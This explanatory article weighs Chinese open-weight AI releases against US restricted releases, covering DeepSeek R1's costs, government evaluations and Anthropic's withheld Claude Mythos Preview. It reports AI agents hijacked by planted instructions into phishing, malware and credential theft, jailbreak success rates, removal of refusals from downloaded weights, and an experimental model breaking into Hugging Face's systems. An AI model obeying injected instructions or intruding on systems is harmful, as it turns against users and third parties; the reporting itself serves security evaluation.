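# Chinese open-weight AI models and the dispute over safety limits on release

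## What is in dispute

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Several Chinese laboratories have released strong open-weight models since January 2025. The leading US laboratories sell access to their best models but do not release the parameters, and in 2026 they delayed or restricted several of those models on safety grounds. Critics argue that these restrictions send customers to Chinese models and protect nobody, because anyone can download a comparable model. Supporters reply that Chinese models lag in the most dangerous capabilities, that testing and gradual release give defenders time to prepare, and that chips and research matter more to the competition than release policy does.

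### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. They contain most of what the model has learned, as Krywko explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without connecting to the developer, train it further on private data, or train away its refusals. A model with a billion parameters fits on a phone, but the largest ones need powerful computers, so many people who use an open model rent it from a hosting company.

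Developers also set legal terms through licences, but terms on commercial use and attribution do nothing to stop a criminal. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) traces a shift towards looser licences. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, then released R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which permits almost everything. Moonshot asks for attribution from services that run Kimi K2 and have over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

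Many of the safeguards on a closed model sit outside the weights, in filters and in staff who watch accounts and close them. A downloaded copy comes without these. The US telecommunications agency NTIA points out that users get around safeguards on closed models too, but that the developer of an open model can neither see what users do nor withdraw their access. Taking the file off Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, does not delete the copies people already have. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server. If someone finds a dangerous flaw after such a release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot stop people from using the old one.

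"Open-weight" is a weaker condition than "open-source", although people use the terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also expects developers to release the training software and all the training data they can legally share. When data cannot be shared, it accepts a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, according to InfoQ (2024). Chinese developers seldom publish training data, so outsiders can test how a model behaves without knowing what it was trained on.

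### From closed service to open release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from a model that nobody outside the company can touch to one published with all its components. Four terms cover most of what happened in 2025 and 2026:

- A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the service of its developer or a partner.
- In a restricted release, only chosen users get access, or the public gets a version with some capabilities switched off.
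- In a staged release, access widens in steps, and each step depends on tests or on what the previous step showed.
- In an open release, the developer publishes the weights.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a restricted release. Vetted organisations use the company's cyber models to find and fix security flaws but, as The Next Web notes, never receive the weights. A two-step release is staged only if the second step depends on a test. Moonshot first sold Kimi K3 as a service and announced at the outset that the weights would follow on a set date, rather than after the model passed a test.

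A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again. This makes the decision to publish unusually important, yet *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compared practice in the European Union, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standards for making it.

### The companies

Six Chinese developers matter most here:

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer.
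- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family, which in September 2025 became the most downloaded on Hugging Face.
- Moonshot AI, a start-up with money from Alibaba and Tencent, makes Kimi.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University, has state investors among its backers and makes GLM.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, publishes models under the name Hy.
- Xiaomi, the phone maker, is a newer entrant whose models were gaining users quickly by the spring of 2026.

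In the US, OpenAI makes GPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini. All three keep their strongest models closed, though OpenAI and Google also publish weaker open-weight families. Meta did much to popularise open weights with Llama in 2023, and the start-up Thinking Machines released an open-weight model, Inkling, in July 2026.

### Why a firm gives its weights away

A shortage of chips partly explains why Chinese laboratories publish models free despite the expense of training them. US export controls limit the chips they can buy, and a laboratory with few chips struggles to serve its users while it trains the next model. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Once the weights are public, hosting companies run the model on machines they have already paid for. Kyle Chan of the Brookings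 Institution called this "an amplifying effect" in an interview with Krywko.

A developer that releases a model openly can still sell its own subscriptions and access. Alibaba has another reason to release Qwen openly, because a firm that builds on it may well rent Alibaba's servers to run it. DeepSeek and Z.ai own no large cloud. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, both work with clients across other companies' infrastructure, and DeepSeek reportedly does so by installing its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. An open release also attracts investors and recruits, a point Tech Policy Press makes about the start-ups that watched DeepSeek become famous.

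Some of the motives for releasing open-weight models are national. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists geopolitical prestige and a wish to undermine the revenue of US laboratories among five reinforcing factors. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for. DeepSeek, however, seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became well known, so it would be a mistake to attribute the releases entirely to a state plan.

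It is unclear whether releasing open-weight models is profitable, and a firm can change its release policy. In May 2026, Anthropic claimed that Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models private. Two months later, Moonshot announced that it would publish its flagship model.

### The argument against restriction, in four claims

The case usually arrives whole. When Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for web-interface coding, David Sacks, the investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, complained of data-centre bans and of a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote, in a post quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). An article in Lawfare places five Chinese model families "at or near the frontier of AI development at a fraction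 of the cost". Taken apart, the argument makes four claims:

1. Several Chinese laboratories match the models that US laboratories restrict.
2. They do so at a fraction of the cost.
3. Restriction therefore adds little safety.
4. Permissive release and light regulation therefore decide the race.

These need different evidence, and the "therefore" in the last two carries a lot.

Testing the first claim requires a comparison with the restricted models themselves, because the models that US laboratories sell to the public are easier to match. The scores also need to come from an independent source, because CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, found that many leading models perform differently in its own tests than in their developers' reports.

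Brookings makes a softer version of the first two claims, saying that Chinese models offer "something like 90% of the capabilities" at a much lower cost. The missing tenth hardly matters to a company that sorts customer emails, but it could be the only part that matters to someone looking for unknown flaws in a bank's software. A low price per token also doesn't guarantee a lower total cost, because the model can use more tokens to finish the same task.

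Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the third claim in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. He argues that once capable models are free to download, restricting American developers will not keep comparable capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. This follows only if the free models are comparable at the dangerous task in question, which a high average score doesn't establish. Stoica's side has a second point, that restrictions also hinder defenders, and it holds even if the Chinese models are somewhat worse. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, safety restrictions on commercial American models got in the way of Hugging Face's investigation, and its staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model to examine the malicious code.

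The fourth claim joins light regulation with publishing weights, though neither policy requires the other. US laboratories began keeping their weights private for commercial reasons, without any law that required it, and they could continue to do so under even the lightest regulation. Sacks's complaint is about regulators. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 2026, makes the separate case for publishing weights. It argues that open models lower costs, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let many outsiders find and repair faults. It also concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

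### The case on the other side

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter in July 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones are a public good. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release. He disagrees with the letter most sharply over whether wide access favours defenders. In biology, he suspects it favours attackers, because a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from common materials, while vaccines and other defences take years. He presents this as a concern that tests should resolve.

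On this view, even a short lead is worth having if defenders use it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that after the company gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The figure comes from the company that sells the model, and it doesn't show how much of the world's software could get the same attention before a comparable open model appeared.

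The reply to the fourth claim is mostly about computing power. Anthropic argues that chips are the most important ingredient, that export controls hold Chinese laboratories back, and that these laboratories stay close partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* roughly estimates what safety rules would cost. If the US has a tenfold advantage in computing power and the rules add 2% to the cost of a training run, the advantage falls to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8 times. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only the added expense and leaves out delays, such as a rule that holds a finished model back for three months.

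The two camps also disagree about how safety rules and the American lead over China affect each other. Sacks expects the rules to end that lead. Anthropic expects laboratories and governments to abandon the rules if the lead is lost, because a close race will put pressure on them to skip precautions.

The weakest point in the opposing case is that testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part, as Amodei himself acknowledges. He thinks this is possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them. Without China's participation, Stoica's objection still holds for any danger that a Chinese open model can pose.

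Everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome. Sacks and other critics see the push for scrutiny as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that shelter the largest firms. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories do stand to gain from this push. The signatories of the open letter include Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, which sell the chips and servers that open models run on, as well as OpenAI.

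### Counting a lag in months

Both camps talk about how many months behind the Chinese models are. To get such a figure, choose a test and a score, find the date on which a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) first reached that score, and count the months until a model from the other group matched it. Suppose three invented models with these results:

| Model | Released | Coding test | Hacking test |
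|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model A | January | 70 | 40 |
| Open model B | May | 71 | 25 |
| Open model C | October | 82 | 41 |

On the coding test, B matches A in May, a lag of four months. On the hacking test, B falls well short, and no open model reaches 40 until October, a lag of nine months. At the start of June, an observer could correctly call the open models four months behind based on the coding test, or at least five months behind based on the hacking test.

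The lag also depends on whether it is counted from a model's completion or its release. If A's developer had finished it in November and held it back for two months, the coding lag would be six months from completion but four from release. Counting from release therefore makes followers look closer to laboratories that hold models back.

Estimates published in 2026 of how far Chinese models lag behind U.S. models ranged from two or three months, in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, to nine months, in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The lag on the dangerous skill is the useful figure for assessing the first and third claims.

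### What "winning" can mean

The fourth claim also needs a finishing line, and people have at least four in mind.

One issue is capability, or who has the best model. US laboratories lead on this. In late November 2026, the top American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, and the top Chinese model scored 47.

Another measure is the number of users, and by some counts China is ahead. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. OpenRouter is a poor sample of worldwide use because it misses people who use a company's own app and firms that run a downloaded copy on their own machines. No central source counts those firms, and Anthropic maintains that businesses still adopt closed frontier models more than Chinese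 open ones.

Revenue is a third meaning, and a model can gain users without bringing in more of it. Developers earn nothing from a download. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that hosts offering the same free model compete until its price approaches the cost of computing. This benefits customers but leaves little for the developer. Chinese open models could in principle reduce American companies' profits without earning much themselves.

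The last dispute is about influence over standards, both developers' technical habits and governments' rules. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a loop in which wide adoption drives improvement and then more adoption. It counts over 100,000 models derived from Qwen and reports that some Chinese training methods have become industry standards. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model. Anthropic instead expects that the political systems that build the most capable AI first will shape the rules for everyone.

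Someone who says China is winning may mean any of these. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans bundle them together, so Chinese strength in open-weight use or electricity supply makes them fear for their lead in capability, which the US has held on benchmarks throughout the past year. On a visit to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big it would have to be, and none of them had a clear answer.

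## DeepSeek R1, January 2025, and the origin of the low-cost claim

The belief that Chinese laboratories match American ones at a fraction of the cost took hold in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek also released R1-Zero, a related experimental model, and six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made the six smaller models by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on data from R1's development.

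DeepSeek compared R1 with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition for high-school students, and o1 79.2%. The two were also nearly level at fixing real software bugs (49.2% and 48.9%). R1 trailed on graduate-level science questions, with 71.5% to o1's 75.7%, and did much worse at recalling facts, with 30.1% to 47.0%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching the service from mainland China. By the spring of 2026, both companies had newer models that scored higher on the same science questions, with 90% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

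On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), which also gives the percentage fall. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reports that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell more than 10%. Investors worried that if a strong model needed so few chips, the industry had been buying too many.

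Officials in Washington suspected DeepSeek of holding advanced Nvidia H100 chips without authorisation. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

### The $5.6 million

The famous cost figure is older than R1. DeepSeek published it in December 2024, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and it describes V3, the general-purpose model whose base version DeepSeek later turned into R1. DeepSeek added up the hours that its chips worked and multiplied them by $2, an assumed hourly rent for an H800, a chip that Nvidia developed for the Chinese market. It did not publish a figure for R1 until September 2025, when a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in the journal *Nature*. That count uses the same method:

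| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The first row accounts for most of the total. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), using 180,000 chip-hours per trillion. On its cluster of 2,048 chips, that comes to about 54 days.

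The V3 figure is a price for one successful training run, and it omits most of what a laboratory pays for:

- Earlier experiments. DeepSeek states plainly that it excluded its prior research and its trials of different designs, algorithms and data.
- Staff. The calculation contains chip-hours and nothing else.
- Buying the hardware. Two months' rent covers only a sliver of a chip's price. If each chip cost $30,000, an illustrative figure, the cluster would cost about $61 million before anyone paid for a building or electricity.
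- The reasoning training that turned the V3 base into R1, which is the $294,000 in the lower half of the table.

The accounts are also oddly circular, because DeepSeek used outputs from a model in the R1 series to train V3 to reason during its final tuning. The 5,000 hours listed for that tuning can't include training the R1-series model, since R1-Zero alone took twenty times as many. DeepSeek also acknowledges that the web pages it collected for V3 contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, though it denies adding such material on purpose. Rivals' allegations of distillation are a separate dispute.

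The R1 figure caused a second round of confusion. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared it with the much larger sums reported for American rivals. But Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that the $294,000 comes on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, V3. The figure also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory work on a smaller model with older A100 chips. Nobody outside the company seems to know what V3 cost in full. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates ranging from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

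### Why the run was cheap

None of this makes the $5.6 million a trick. DeepSeek used real methods for saving computation, and the most important is mixture-of-experts.

In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for any one token. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts. When a token arrives, a router scores the experts on how well they suit it and picks the few with the highest scores. A few shared experts run every time. If u is the token's representation as it enters the layer, the layer's output is

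u + S(u) + Σ gᵢEᵢ(u)

where S(u) is the combined output of the shared experts, Eᵢ(u) is the output of the i-th selectable expert, and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives it. The weight is zero for every expert that the router doesn't pick, so the computer can skip those experts altogether.

A router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the others idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty during training, but too large a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adjusts the selection scores after each training step, lowering them for overloaded experts and raising them for underused ones, and adds only a very small penalty.

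As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, the total would have been 18 times larger, and at the same rate the cost in the first row of the table would be about $97 million. This comparison overstates the saving, because a much smaller dense model might have performed as well as V3. The operation count also allows a rough check of DeepSeek's claimed 2.664 million chip-hours. If the claim is right, each chip did about 340 trillion operations a second, around a third of an H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That is an ordinary rate for a well-run cluster, so the claim is believable.

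A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but not memory use. The model may use any of its experts for the next token, so all 671 billion parameters have to stay in memory. Someone who downloads R1 still needs a powerful server to run it, which is one reason DeepSeek released the smaller models.

Other savings came from doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, from storing a compressed record of earlier text while the model writes, and from scheduling the work so that chips keep calculating while data travels between them. The reasoning stage had an economy of its own. R1-Zero learned from problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics with a definite answer. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for the group:

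advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right answers more likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. Here, the group average replaces that model. R1-Zero's score on the high-school competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

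DeepSeek published all of these methods and let outside scientists examine R1 for *Nature*. "DeepSeek basically showed its hand," said Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. This kind of review can test an algorithm, but it is a poor way to check how much a company spent on research.

### The American government's tests

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its May update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

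The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. i-HLS, which covered the full report, puts the gap at up to 80% more tasks, but says the models performed similarly on science and general knowledge. Exam-style questions alone would therefore have made DeepSeek look nearly level, although it was well behind on hacking, the skill that matters most to the argument over restriction.

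CAISI found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks, which contradicted January's low-cost claim. CAISI measured the cost of completing tasks rather than the price per token. Guo and colleagues admit that R1 sometimes "overthinks" simple questions, which uses extra tokens that the per-token price doesn't reflect.

CAISI tested safeguards in two ways. In one, models acting as agents carried out tasks for a user and encountered malicious instructions planted by a third party. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow those instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. In the other, testers made overtly malicious requests, worded with a common jailbreaking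 technique to get past the models' refusals. R1-0528 complied with 94% of these requests and the American models with 8%. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The obvious objection to the evaluation is that a US government body was judging a foreign competitor. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". Outsiders cannot rerun the private benchmarks, though keeping them private also stops developers from training on the answers. *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, published by Tom's Hardware, notes that CAISI devised its own test for political narratives because no standard one existed.

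This is a good reason to distrust the emphasis, but a weaker reason to distrust the scores. DeepSeek acknowledges in its own paper that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and it rates the model's built-in safety as moderate. CAISI has also published a result favorable to DeepSeek since then, finding in May 2026 that V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI would be unlikely to publish that if it simply reported what its minister wanted to hear. The result also means that the 2025 cost finding applied only to the models tested at the time.

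The choice of comparisons is easier to criticise. The 35% figure comes from a comparison with a single American model, so it shows only that a buyer could find one cheaper alternative to V3.1. NIST's headline that DeepSeek lags in "cost" greatly overstates this result. The safeguard tests also favoured the American side in timing, because GPT-5 appeared about ten weeks after R1-0528.

The 94% figure is less useful than the hijacking result, because a criminal with the weights could remove even excellent refusals. NIST (2026) later included that warning with its tests of another Chinese model. The hijacking result concerns honest businesses that build agents on DeepSeek's models and don't want to remove any safeguards.

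### What the price did and did not prove

DeepSeek showed with R1 that a laboratory with experienced researchers, tested code and thousands of chips could carry out the final training of a model close to o1 for about $6 million in chip time. This was surprising, and the arithmetic is correct. A newcomer with $6 million could not have done the same. The figure can be compared with an American rival's spending only if the rival's figure also covers just one final training run.

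Investors' inference that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips was also shaky. Cheaper training lets a laboratory train a bigger model on the chips it already has, and reasoning models use more computation per answer. Nvidia made the second point on the day of the crash, when it called R1 a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means improving answers by using more computation to produce them. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but R1-Zero's answers did grow longer as its scores rose.

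DeepSeek trained R1 on H800 chips. According to The Decoder, Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered them before the American restrictions took effect. R1 therefore shows what a skilled team could do with chips it had bought in time, but is weak evidence of what a laboratory that can't get any could do. Some people nevertheless took R1 as proof that export controls had failed.

R1's low cost came from the model's design and the way DeepSeek trained it, not from open release or light regulation. R1 would have cost the same if DeepSeek had kept the weights private, and a closed American laboratory can also use a mixture-of-experts design. Open release did affect how far the model spread. By September 2025, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model on the site.

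## Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, a model withheld from the public

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, one of the areas in which CAISI found DeepSeek furthest behind. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said that it did not plan to make it generally available. Only the vetted organisations in Project Glasswing could use it. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published a model card for a model it wasn't selling.

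*Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

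Exploiting a flaw means writing code that uses it to break in or cause damage, which is a different skill from finding the flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the ability to write exploits as a primary motive for the restricted release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers compared Mythos Preview with the older Claude Opus 4.6 on flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, had since fixed. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The test left out some of Firefox's protections, so the result does not mean that the model found 181 ways to take over a real browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight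 and had a complete exploit by morning.

Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so any laboratory that makes similar improvements should expect a similar result.

### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, independently tested Mythos Preview on short security puzzles and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, the model succeeded 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete the whole simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Opus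 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same result AISI had published for Mythos Preview a month before.

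According to Epoch AI, people who said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were often looking at results for the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Glasswing's members received the stronger version.

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

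### What the partners received

Glasswing began with 11 named partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, which they could use to scan their own code and the open-source code they depended on.

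Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On the day of the announcement, Simon Willison, an independent software developer, judged the restriction necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

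### The defender's head start

The case for restricting the model depends on a sequence of events:

1. Defenders use the model to find flaws while attackers have nothing comparable.
2. Someone checks that each flaw is real and reports it privately to the software's maintainers.
3. The maintainers write a patch and release it.
4. Users install the patch.
5. Attackers get a comparable model, and the flaws that defenders fixed are no longer there to exploit.

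For any particular flaw, the head start helps only if the first four steps finish before the fifth. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because developers can fix flaws before they ship new code. They point to fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, though people once feared they would mostly help attackers. But in the short term, attackers could have the advantage if laboratories release such models carelessly.

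In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. By convention, someone who finds a software flaw waits 90 days after reporting it before making it public. Maintainers who received a report in early June and took the full 90 days would release a patch in early September. Users would then have about three months to install it before the earliest date in Anthropic's forecast, which is enough time in theory.

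### How many flaws were fixed

By 22 May, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The report doesn't give the total number of flaws the partners fixed, so Mozilla's figure can't be generalized to the others.

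The record is clearer for open-source software, because Anthropic keeps a public count. Openwall (2026), a security site, preserved the figures from 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

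The share doubled, but the backlog roughly tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, while maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. The first explanation no longer applied by November. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, they would have covered only 39% of those flaws after more than five months.

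Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws by May, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. The most likely cause of the backlog is that maintainers were overloaded. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

Companies that fix their own code can patch flaws much faster. Customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This is encouraging for defenders, but it complicates the case for restriction because anyone could buy access to Opus 4.7.

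Some of the reported flaws were also less serious than they first appeared. In April, outside reviewers gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those examined, were that severe. VulnCheck, a security company, also questions the flaws' severity and describes a set of findings that included three false positives, one harmless bug and one confirmed vulnerability. More than 3,000 of the reports in the November count went to maintainers without an outside check, so the share of real flaws patched is probably somewhat above 12%.

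The security writer Bruce Schneier is harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He calls the programme a "fantastic PR move", denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic partly answers the last complaint by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding, which anyone can check against the details once they are released. Until then, outsiders can't judge whether the finding matters.

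The two sides disagree less about his other objection than it seems. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6, which was already public, found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Their stronger claim is about writing exploits, and the Firefox comparison and AISI's simulations both support it.

### What would make the head start worthless

A rival model could arrive too soon for defenders. By May, the closed model GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first result on the simulation. An open-weight rival would be worse for defenders, which makes the July results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same simulation especially important. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the new hacking skills as a continuation of a long trend and warns that distillation makes them more likely to spread. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of security tasks that models can complete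 was doubling every 4.7 months. It later found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat that trend, but it couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last.

Publishing a patch can also put users at risk, because it shows attackers where the flaw was before everyone has installed the fix. Turning that information into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks, but Mythos Preview does it faster and without help. A patched flaw may therefore be more dangerous than an undiscovered one if few people install the patch. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release the fix, and warns that this doesn't mean users have widely installed it.

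By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. If software contains far more flaws than defenders can fix, attackers with a similar model will find some that remain unfixed. Fixing some still helps, especially in programs that billions of devices use, but it doesn't make those programs safe.

The head start also depends on Anthropic keeping the model to itself. In late March, shortly before the announcement, the company accidentally leaked almost 2,000 files of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The files did not contain a model's weights, but a similar leak of Mythos Preview's weights would have ended the head start at once.

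### Scarce computing power and commercial advantage

Some sceptics suspected that Anthropic restricted access because it lacked the computing capacity to serve the model widely. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, describes this suspicion growing as Claude's service became less reliable. Anthropic replied that the restriction was purely about safety.

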